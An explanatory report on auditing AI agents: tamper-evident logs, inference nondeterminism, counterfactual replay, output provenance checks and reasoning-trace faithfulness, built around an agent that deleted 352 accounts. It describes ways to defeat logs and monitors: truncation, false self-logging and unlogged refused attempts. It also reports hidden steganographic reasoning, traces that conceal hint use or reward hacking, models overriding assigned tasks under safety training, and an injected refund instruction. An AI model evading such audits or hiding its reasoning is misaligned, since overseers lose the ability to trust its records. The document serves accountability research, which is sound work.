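An event can be missing from the log even when the chain is unbroken. For example, a deletion made with an old administrator password would bypass the logging software, just as it would bypass Rhodes and Kang's validator. Finding the omission requires comparing the log with a second source, such as the database's own log.

PunkGo leaves some events out of its log by design. In one test, five of 20 actions targeted parts of the system that the agent had no permission to change. PunkGo refused all five and recorded none of them. Zhang argues that repeated attempts would use up an agent's resource budget, but in the process described, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before deducting anything from that budget. If an agent tried a hundred forbidden actions before finding one that worked, an investigator would have no record of the refused attempts.

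An unbroken chain also doesn't show that an entry is true. In PunkGo, the agent runs a command itself and then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that these hashes have the right format, but not that they match any real input or output. If an agent deleted 352 accounts and reported 312, its entry would still be valid. Zhang accepts this limit and values the record for establishing who claimed what, and when.

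Cutting off the end of a log leaves no mismatch either. If the administrator removes entry 4, the first three still pass verification, and the log ends with an approved deletion that seems never to have run. Sharif proposes ending each session with a close record that contains the number of entries and a hash of the whole chain. If that record is missing, monitoring software should flag the session and add a substitute close record that gives a crash as the cause.

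A missing close record shows that the end of the log is missing, but not why. An administrator who removed both the deletion entry and the close record could claim that the system had crashed. A hash anchored outside the company after those entries were written would show that the log had contained more entries.

### Who writes the log, and when

An agent that writes its own log can omit an action or describe it incorrectly. Sharif allows self-written logs only where little depends on verifying the agent's identity. Otherwise, he recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the entries and sign them with its own key. His draft is inconsistent, because the detailed signing instructions use the agent's key. If the agent can reach that key, it can sign a false entry.

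Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. This is plausible for software that only copies what passes through it, but less plausible for the company that runs the software. If that company has lost 40 customers' accounts, for example, it may have good reason to want the records changed.

*Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends records that an outside party can verify without privileged access to the provider's systems. Sharif's draft describes one way to do this. The company keeps a searchable copy of the log for daily use, while a compliance team or outside auditor controls an append-only copy. Software compares the two hourly or daily.

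Even an independent gateway would miss the nightly job, which doesn't pass through it, so the investigator would also need the database's log to explain the extra 40 accounts.

When an entry is written matters as much as who writes it. If the software records the deletion only afterwards, a crash in between leaves the accounts deleted with no entry. An entry written only beforehand can describe a deletion that never ran, as in Rhodes and Kang's system, and it can't include the actual total of 352.

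An entry written beforehand can also show that a policy check came before the action, which a later entry can't. Sharif added a requirement for such entries to his draft after people who had built software for it pointed out that the first version lacked one. The current version requires an entry before execution whenever a policy check blocks a decision or refers it to a person. In high-risk systems, it requires one entry before and another after every action that changes something outside the agent. For the deletion, the two entries would show 312 accounts authorised and 352 removed.

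However, whoever writes an entry also chooses the label "before execution". In one of the draft's examples, a payment agent checks a customer against a sanctions list. The entry is labelled "before execution" but includes how long the check took, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. An outside timestamp is better evidence, especially if the investigator can compare it with the tool's own record of when the call arrived.

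### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's proposal defines a concrete format, but nobody has adopted it as a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a temporary working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual submission with no intended status. The current version, 01, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

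Every entry has twelve mandatory fields. They identify the entry, the session, the agent and its version, and record the time, type of action, details and outcome. They also show whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action, and link the entry to the previous one.

The hash chain works slightly differently from the four-entry example. Each entry stores the hash of the entire previous entry, including the hash inside it:

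prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1))

Before hashing, the software writes the previous entry in a standard form so that field order and extra spaces can't change the hash. If an entry is altered, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The last entry has no successor, so a signature or an anchor has to protect it.

The format covers blocked actions well, with a separate outcome for them and nine standard reasons, including a missing permission and a repeated request. But the outcome "success" has two meanings. In an entry written before execution, it means the agent had permission to proceed, and in one written afterwards, it means the action worked. Anyone counting successful deletions would have to separate the two kinds of entry.

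Some of the details an investigator needs are optional or missing. The model's name and a hash of what the approver saw are optional, and the log has no field for the person who made the request. It contains a hash of the tool's arguments but not the arguments themselves. Nian and colleagues' result implies that an auditor with only the mandatory fields couldn't determine whether an approved model made the call or whether the call stayed below 320 accounts. A company can add fields, and can store the original data elsewhere and link it to the log.

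The draft's legal mapping may also be unreliable. Sharif lists recording the period of each use and the reference database as general requirements of the EU's AI Act, while FINOS lists them as additional requirements for biometric identification systems.

### Evidence on current practice

In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 41 of 203 developers (20%) said they log or audit agent actions, while 63% require approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restrict what agents can access. The respondents were volunteers recruited mainly online and don't represent all developers. Some may also use software that keeps records but not think of it as logging. Still, the gap suggests that developers put more effort into controlling actions beforehand than into recording them.

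Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, using a scanner they developed. They report 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical by the scanner. Most findings (64%) concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that systems with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. But a project could have many of these flaws and still log every action, and the researchers acknowledge that the scan didn't measure auditability directly.

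The number of findings may also overstate the security problems. Only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest confidence category. The group also scanned OpenClaw with a newer version of the scanner, which produced 680 findings. An automated review classed 615 of these as probable false alarms. Most of the 615 concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the same false alarm rate may not apply to the six projects.

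Their survey of earlier work is more directly relevant. Among the approaches they examined, only two protected records against undetected changes.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

The log entries take up little space. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day needs 10 to 20 megabytes of storage a day, or about 4 to 7 gigabytes a year before compression. Hashing and signing add about 2 milliseconds per entry. These estimates exclude the original prompts, documents and tool outputs, which can be much larger.

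FINOS recommends deciding how much to keep according to the stakes:

| Tier | What the organisation keeps | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security events and a written justification for keeping so little | Low-stakes work with human oversight, or cases where a leak would be worse than a missing record |
| 1 | Prompts, data flows, tool calls and outcomes | Moderate-stakes work and testing |
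| 2 | The model's reasoning before each tool call as well | Decisions that affect customers or have a large business impact |
| 3 | Full context and protection against tampering as well | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems |

At FINOS's Tier 0, human oversight replaces the detailed log. Evidence on approval prompts shows that people often approve dangerous actions, so there is little reason to rely on this oversight. FINOS also reserves protection against tampering for Tier 3, although it costs far less than generating and storing the reasoning that Tier 2 requires. A company that only needs to know what happened could reasonably add signatures and outside anchors to a Tier 1 log.

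Detailed logs can create security and privacy risks, because tool arguments may contain passwords and tool outputs may contain customers' personal data. If the company logged every field of the 352 accounts, its log would preserve information the deletion was supposed to remove. Account numbers would be enough to identify the extra 40 accounts, and the company could keep those numbers in a separate store with tighter access.

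Sharif's format logs hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the originals. This reduces the damage from a leak but doesn't make the data anonymous. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the content, but someone can guess the content and check whether the hash matches. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. Adding a long, secret random value before hashing would prevent such guessing, but the draft doesn't require one.

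Erasing an entry at a customer's request would normally break the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the entry with a "tombstone", which records when and why the company removed the content and keeps the original hash so that the next entry still matches. But an administrator could also use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing approval and give a privacy request as the reason. The company should therefore require someone other than the log's administrator to approve each tombstone.

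Zhang suggests encrypting entries with a separate key for each person or organisation they concern. The hashes would cover the encrypted text, so the company could destroy a customer's key without breaking any links. PunkGo doesn't yet include this feature. Destroying the key would also prevent a later investigator from reading what the agent had done with that customer's account.

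## Whether a recorded run can be reproduced

An investigator of the 352 deletions would want to know whether rerunning the recorded process would produce the same call. Rerunning can mean playing back the model's stored outputs, having the model compute them again, or starting many new runs and counting how often the same call occurs.

### Playback, recomputation and resampling

| Method | What the model does | Question it answers |
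|---|---|---|
| Playback | Nothing, because the software reads its stored outputs | Given what the model wrote, did the rest of the system behave as recorded? |
| Recomputation | Runs once, with the same input and settings | Did this model produce this output from this input? |
| Resampling | Runs many times on the same input | Does the agent usually do this, or was it a rare event? |

Playback is the most dependable way to reproduce a recorded run. *PACE* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' tool use that feeds stored model outputs and tool events back through the software and checks each policy decision against the record. A separate mode calls the model again, but its results count only as a "non-deterministic replication". In the deletion case, playback could confirm that the commit gate lets the call through when it has that approval. It couldn't confirm that the model wrote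 the call, because it uses the stored text without checking where it came from.

Rerunning the model tests whether it wrote the recorded call, but a mismatch doesn't prove that someone altered the log, because the same model can produce different text on different runs.

Resampling estimates how often the agent would repeat the action. Suppose the investigator gives the agent the employee's request 100 times, each time in a fresh copy of the database. If the agent asks to delete accounts by status in 97 runs, that is its normal behaviour. If it does so in only 3, the original run was unusual, but an agent handling 1,000 such requests a month would still do it about 30 times.

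### Why the same prompt can give different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In practice, the same prompt often gives different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and the text should be the same every time.

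The cause lies in how computers add. They store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation. The order of the additions can therefore change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding removes 0.1 because it is so small compared with 10²⁰. This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In another example from the post, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals.

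The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the server divides the work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work unpredictably, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical results every time.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. To add four numbers for a single request, the GPU may split the job between two processing units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, each unit has enough to do, so a single unit adds all four numbers for a request, computing ((a + b) + c) + d. The user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, and an ordinary audit log doesn't record that number.

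The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But each token the model generates becomes part of its input, so one changed token can alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's output varies when the same prompt is repeated. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

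The company then replaced the relevant GPU programs, known as kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical, but generation was slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

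### How small chances of divergence add up

If each token has the same independent chance p of diverging, a run of n tokens repeats exactly with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each token has a probability p = 1/10,000 of differing on a rerun, a run of n = 5,000 tokens repeats exactly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The probability falls to about 14% at 20,000 tokens and less than 1% at 50,000. An agent that works on a task for hours can easily write 50,000 tokens.

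In practice, the risk of divergence is concentrated where two tokens nearly tie, as at the 103rd token of the Feynman texts. It can also be much higher than 1 in 10,000 per token. The most common Feynman text made up only 7.8% of the runs. If the risk were the same at every token, it would have to be at least about 1 in 390 to produce so little agreement over 1,000 tokens.

But an investigator rarely needs identical text. If the agent phrases a sentence differently but makes the same tool call with the same arguments, the difference in wording had no effect on the deletion. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones and doesn't claim that a replay is exact.

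### What inference software supports in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer optional modes based on batch-invariant kernels. vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. It first ran on only two recent series of NVIDIA GPUs, but now also runs on older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both modes by changing the batch, splitting the prompt differently, reusing stored computations, and having the model read a finished text instead of generating it. After each change, they checked whether the next-token scores were identical to the last bit. The table totals their results over 784 comparisons per model. Where it gives two numbers, they come from two implementations of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

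| Software | Identical results, Llama 3.1 8B | Identical results, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 784 | 209 / 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 784 / 402 | 291 / 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so its mode worked on the model for which its developers vouch. A company shouldn't assume that it works for others. Vosti is the researchers' own system, and they support its perfect score with a machine-checked proof. Different scores also don't always change the chosen token, so the table overstates how often the text itself would differ.

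Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary with the model and workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in how much text SGLang produces per second with Llama 3 models. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels on much larger models. Their alternative keeps most of the fast kernels and pads every batch to the same size while the model generates text. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding.

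A provider also has a reason not to offer determinism to individual customers. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs it forces the whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut output by 56% in one example. So a company that rents its model will often be unable to recompute a logged output exactly.

Even a deterministic mode guarantees reproducibility only for one fixed setup. *BlockLock* (2026) limits its guarantee to the same hardware, software and numerical precision. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that outputs can differ between types of GPU even when everything else is the same. That project made linear layers, an important class of operations, give identical results on three GPU generations.

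### What else has to stay the same

Exact arithmetic helps reproduce a run only if the agent receives the same inputs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists these inputs as including the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the rule for when to stop and the state of the environment. It recommends recording both the settings the company requested and those its software sent. The record should also include the random seed, the number from which software derives its random choices, although a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will repeat a run.

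Reproducing the deletion requires restoring the environment it ran in. Even a perfectly recomputed call would delete either 312 or 352 accounts, depending on whether the restored database dates from before or after the nightly job. If "inactive" means no login for a year, a replay three months later would find more inactive accounts unless the software also restored the original date.

Companies can keep copies of prompts, tools and data, but usually not of a hosted model. Providers eventually switch off old models, and then nobody outside the provider can run the version named in the log. The company can still play back the recorded run, but it can't recompute or resample it, so it can no longer find out whether a harmful action was typical of that agent. Testing the successor model won't settle the question, because the successor may behave differently.

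A company can reduce this loss by resampling soon after an incident, while the model is still available, and by asking the provider for continued access during investigations. For high-stakes tasks, it could also choose an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and archive it with the software that runs it.

### Recording and replaying an agent's run

Record-and-replay is an established method for debugging ordinary software. For an agent it works roughly as follows:

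1. During the original run, a recorder saves everything the surrounding software couldn't work out by itself, including the model's outputs, the tools' replies and the time.
2. In the replay, the software starts from the same initial state and runs again.
3. Whenever it reaches a model call, it receives the stored output.
4. Whenever it reaches a tool call, it compares the call with the recorded one and receives the stored reply, so no account disappears a second time.
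5. If the calls differ, the replay stops and reports where.

Such a recording carries the same privacy risks as a detailed log. *Chronicle* (2026), a replay system for testing agents, removes secrets and personal data before it stores anything. This protects customers, but it can prevent the run from being recomputed exactly, because the model would receive a placeholder where it originally received a name.

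### Changing one input to see whether it mattered

In counterfactual replay, the investigator restores the run to a chosen point, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The investigator could run the agent 100 times with the hidden instruction and 100 times without it. If the agent issued a refund in 90 runs with the instruction and in 2 without it, the instruction almost certainly caused the refund.

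Many methods skip this experiment and instead have a person or a second model read the finished log and name the step that went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that such a judgement is only a guess about what would have happened if that step had been different.

The changed run may soon make calls that the original run did not, though. If the agent now asks for each customer's last login date, for example, the recording has no reply to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore calls for an explicit rule for unmatched calls. The investigator could let the agent use the real tools, but their data may have changed and the agent's actions would have real effects. A simulated environment avoids these problems if someone has built one, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns the later steps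 where it can and otherwise predicts their outcome. A predicted outcome is weaker evidence because it can be wrong.

Randomness can also make an irrelevant early step seem to affect the outcome, because an agent that continues from that step makes all its later choices again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before a decision fixed and compares only the decision itself. This comparison is cleaner, but it doesn't show whether the final result would have changed.

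A rerun can also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. After a failure, another model chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checking that every earlier observation matches the record byte for byte, and lets the agent continue five times from the new action. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is

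repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, but no difference between models was statistically significant. Every model left the same 5 failures unrepaired. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred reliably, so the method may work less well for occasional ones.

A repair can also succeed without undoing the original cause. Replacing the agent's call with one that listed the 312 approved accounts would have saved the other 40, but it wouldn't have changed the nightly job.

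The 40 accounts were lost because the call selected accounts by status and the nightly job changed the status of some of them. Removing either factor would have saved the accounts, so testing the factors one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the effect between them using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

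Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published total effect implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides afresh. The chance of failure is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the agent redoes both steps, 0.3 if it redoes one, and 1 if it redoes neither. Fixing a step at its original, wrong action adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it is the first step fixed and 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 if it is the second. Each step's share is the average:

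(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The two shares add up to 0.91, the full rise from 0.09 to 1. Shah's software estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45. These numbers measure causes and don't determine who should be held accountable for the failure.

### Testing which model wrote an output

An outside auditor may doubt that a logged output came from the stated model. The provider could have used a cheaper model, or someone could have edited the text before it was logged. If the auditor has the same model, software and hardware in a deterministic mode, one rerun is enough to check the output. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, real providers use varied software and several types of GPU, so the auditor usually has to allow for small differences between the rerun and the logged output.

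*TOPLOC* (2025) does this with the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text:

1. While the model runs, the provider records the largest activations and their positions in a compact code.
2. The auditor later runs the stated model on the same text and computes those activations again.
3. The auditor compares each pair of numbers by exponent and mantissa. In 3.45 × 10³, the exponent is 3 and the mantissa is 3.45.
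4. The output passes if few exponents differ and the mean and median differences between mantissas stay below set limits.

A different model should produce much larger differences than rounding does. Strict limits reject honest providers, but loose ones may accept a slightly altered model.

The check takes less time than the original run because the auditor's model can read the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token. But reading the text this way also changes the rounding. In Qin and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 on standard vLLM, reading and generating gave identical scores in only 53 of 384 comparisons, so an auditor who insisted on exact equality would reject honest work.

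DiFR has one version that examines only the text and another that compares compressed activations. The activation version needs far fewer tokens, but the provider has to save the compressed activations during the run. Both DiFR and TOPLOC require access to the model, so for a closed model only the provider or an auditor it trusts can do the check. They would still need access to the model after it is retired.

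Trusted hardware lets an auditor check which software and model were used without rerunning the model. A processor with a protected area signs a statement identifying the software and model loaded into that area, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The extra computing is modest because the model runs more or less normally. But the provider must have used such hardware for the original run, and the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection.

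A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular computation gave a particular result, without revealing secret data such as the model's parameters. The auditor can check the proof without having the model or trusting the hardware. But proving every step of a large model's computation takes far more computing than running the model, so for everyday agent logs, rerunning a random sample of outputs is more practical.

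### Proving that a committed procedure was followed

The idea of using such proofs for accountability is older than today's agents. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, wrote about automated decisions such as visa lotteries and the selection of taxpayers for audits. They wanted authorities to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they applied the same announced rules in every case. This has four parts:

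- The authority used the same policy for each decision.
- It fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

Publishing everything would make it easy to check whether a recorded run can be reproduced, but it would also expose private data and help tax cheats. Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments instead. An authority publishes a short code for a document, which doesn't reveal the contents but prevents the authority from later substituting a different document.

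The authority commits cryptographically to its policy, the inputs in a case and the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the policy to the inputs gives the outcome. The public can check the proof without seeing any of the three, and a court can later order the authority to reveal them.

Random choices need special care because a dishonest official could rerun a lottery until a favored person won. The United States' diversity visa lottery took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw to check it. Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving all random choices from one recorded seed. The seed would combine values the authority can't manipulate, such as a number from the applicant and another that the authority committed to in advance.

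An agent's operator could cheat in the same way, by running the agent twenty times and logging only the run that looks best. Recomputing that run would confirm it as genuine. Fixing the seed beforehand would expose this selection if the software always gave the same text for the same seed. According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode does so even at temperatures above zero.

The scheme fits agents less well than lotteries because a lottery's policy is a set of written rules, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on billions of parameters that nobody can read as rules. A proof that the committed model produced the deletion call wouldn't show that the call followed the company's deletion policy. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied procedure can still be a bad one. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie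 in wider social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes.

A proof also covers only the inputs that someone committed to, so Kroll and colleagues want systems to record every interaction with their environment as an explicit input. If the company had committed to the agent's instructions and the employee's request but not to the state of the database, a valid proof would cover the call but not the 40 accounts that the nightly job had added.

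## What a reasoning trace does and does not explain

Someone investigating the 352 deletions could establish exactly what the agent did and still want to know, for example, why it asked the tool to delete accounts by status when it could have listed the 312 accounts the engineer had approved. The reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote before making the tool call, often contains useful evidence, but it doesn't record everything that determined the call.

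### How a model produces a trace

Models learn to write traces through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this teaches them to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The reward depends mostly on the result, so a model can do well without describing its own computation accurately.

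Writing out intermediate steps helps a model because each token it writes becomes part of its input. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then read both numbers back and add them to get 408. Without those steps, it would have to finish the calculation internally before writing the first digit. The trace works like scratch paper, and the model may need it to solve long problems.

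But the model uses billions of internal operations to produce each token, and the trace contains only the token that came out. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the output. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways it can fail:

- In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has already settled on an answer and writes a plausible argument for it.
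- In scaffolding, the model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation. In an extreme case from 2024, Pfau and colleagues trained small models to solve certain problems after writing nothing but rows of dots.
- In steganography, the model hides information in its choice or order of words, where an ordinary reader won't notice it.

Each failure needs its own test. To test for scaffolding, a researcher can edit the trace and let the model continue. If the researcher changes 68 to 86 in the multiplication and the model answers 426, it was using the written number. If it still answers 408, it got the result some other way. To test for steganography, the researcher rewords the trace without changing its meaning and checks whether the model does worse. To test for post-hoc rationalisation, researchers usually plant a hint. Davies and Bearman found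 no leading developer that reports results for all three tests.

### Raw traces, summaries and explanations on request

Three different texts can end up in a log as the model's "reasoning":

| Text | Where it comes from | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model, before it acts | Any influence that the model didn't put into words |
| Summary | The provider's software, working from the raw trace | The same, plus whatever the summary dropped |
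| Explanation on request | The model, after it has acted | The same, and it may describe a method the model never used |

The explanations a model gives on request are the weakest evidence of its reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives an example. The researchers asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59 and explain how it had done it. It described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it knew from its training data. The researchers examined its internal computation and found that it had instead used one process to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit.

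If an investigator asked the agent the next morning why it deleted 352 accounts, the model would write a plausible answer from whatever text it was given, without access to the computation that produced the deletion call.

The reasoning text a company can store depends on its provider. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on running models, reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw trace. Google's Vertex AI service shows the full reasoning in its console, but software that calls the model receives only a signed code that can't be read as reasoning. This account is second-hand and doesn't fully match the providers' 2025 documentation, in which Anthropic and Google both described the text they returned as a summary. A company should therefore check which kind of text it is storing and label it in the log.

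The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and found that the interface didn't consistently supply even summaries of the model's reasoning. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. A company that rents its model may therefore be unable to keep the reasoning that FINOS recommends logging.

Providers have reasons to withhold raw traces. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose access for qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the developer. Several developers have already shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a risk assessment in early 2026. The proposal doesn't include deployers, so a company that has to explain an incident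 might need to ask one of these outsiders to read the trace for it.

### Testing traces with planted hints

The hint test relies on the researcher knowing something that influenced the answer. *CRoS* (2026), a study of a training method meant to make traces more faithful, uses a careful version:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
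3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer. The hint very probably caused the switch.
4. Read the traces from those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint's influence.

The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint) / (switched to the hinted answer)

Suppose the model answers 600 questions correctly and changes its answer on 120 of them after seeing the hint. If 30 of those 120 traces acknowledge the hint, the rate is 25%. The other 480 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answer, so there is no reason for it to appear in the trace.

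*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. The researchers biased the models' answers, either by giving them worked examples in which the right answer was always option A or by having the user suggest an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, were built before developers trained models to reason at length, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

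Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, they trained models in settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned the hint.

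What does a rate of 25% mean for someone reading a single trace? Suppose a misleading note in a customer's file influences an agent's decision in half of all cases. The trace mentions the note in 25% of those cases and never mentions it otherwise. If the trace is silent, the chance that the note influenced the decision is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%

Investigators can learn a lot from what a trace contains but very little from what it omits. In this case, the omission lowered the chance only from 50% to 43%, whereas a mention would have settled the question.

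The measured rates depend on details of the test, partly because a model may change its answer by chance. On a question with one right option and three wrong ones, about a third of random changes from the right answer would land on the hinted option. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions, where a chance match is unlikely.

Another problem is that studies define acknowledgement differently. *CRoS* uses a language model to judge whether the trace explicitly acknowledges the hint's influence. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead searches the trace for seven groups of patterns, such as "the hint" or "the prompt says", and counts a match in any group as an acknowledgement. A trace that mentions the hint only to dismiss it could pass the pattern search even if the model then followed the hint. Rates from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

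Results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent system cards consistently report some unfaithful reasoning, although less in more powerful models. OpenAI's card suggests that Astra's traces are less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations.

A trace can also mislead without omitting an argument. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models whose safety training leads them to depart from the task they were given. GPT-4o's typical trace covered the structure of the document and left out the fact that the model was overriding the task. Claude's typical trace contained a responsible-looking safety assessment in place of the assigned task. DeepSeek's traces made the same substitution in 5.3% of cases when the model had a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and in 14.6% when it didn't. Because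 a reader would need the original instruction to notice this substitution, an investigator should read a trace alongside the request.

### Whether an incomplete trace is worth reading

Researchers disagree about what follows from these results. Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that people should not treat a trace as an explanation of a model's decision. A fluent, step-by-step argument invites trust even when it doesn't reflect the model's computation. In medicine or law, someone might accept a decision because the written reasons look sound, even though something else produced it. Barez and colleagues want independent checks of whether the stated reasons caused the answer.

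*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, is more hopeful. It argues that when a task is hard enough, the model has to use the trace as working memory, so at least some of the reasoning must appear in text that people can read. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to. A monitor, usually a second model that reads the trace, can therefore catch some signs of bad intentions, though it will miss others. The paper calls this opportunity "fragile" because changes in training or design could remove it.

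Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness. It asks how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour. OpenAI measures it with three kinds of test. In one kind, the monitor has to detect whether a planted change, such as a hint, affected the answer. In another, it has to identify the steps the model took, for example which theorem it used. In the third, it has to predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. OpenAI's score combines two rates:

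g-mean² = (share of real cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything, because it would clear none of the other cases and score 0.

In these tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. The monitors also generally did better when the traces were longer.

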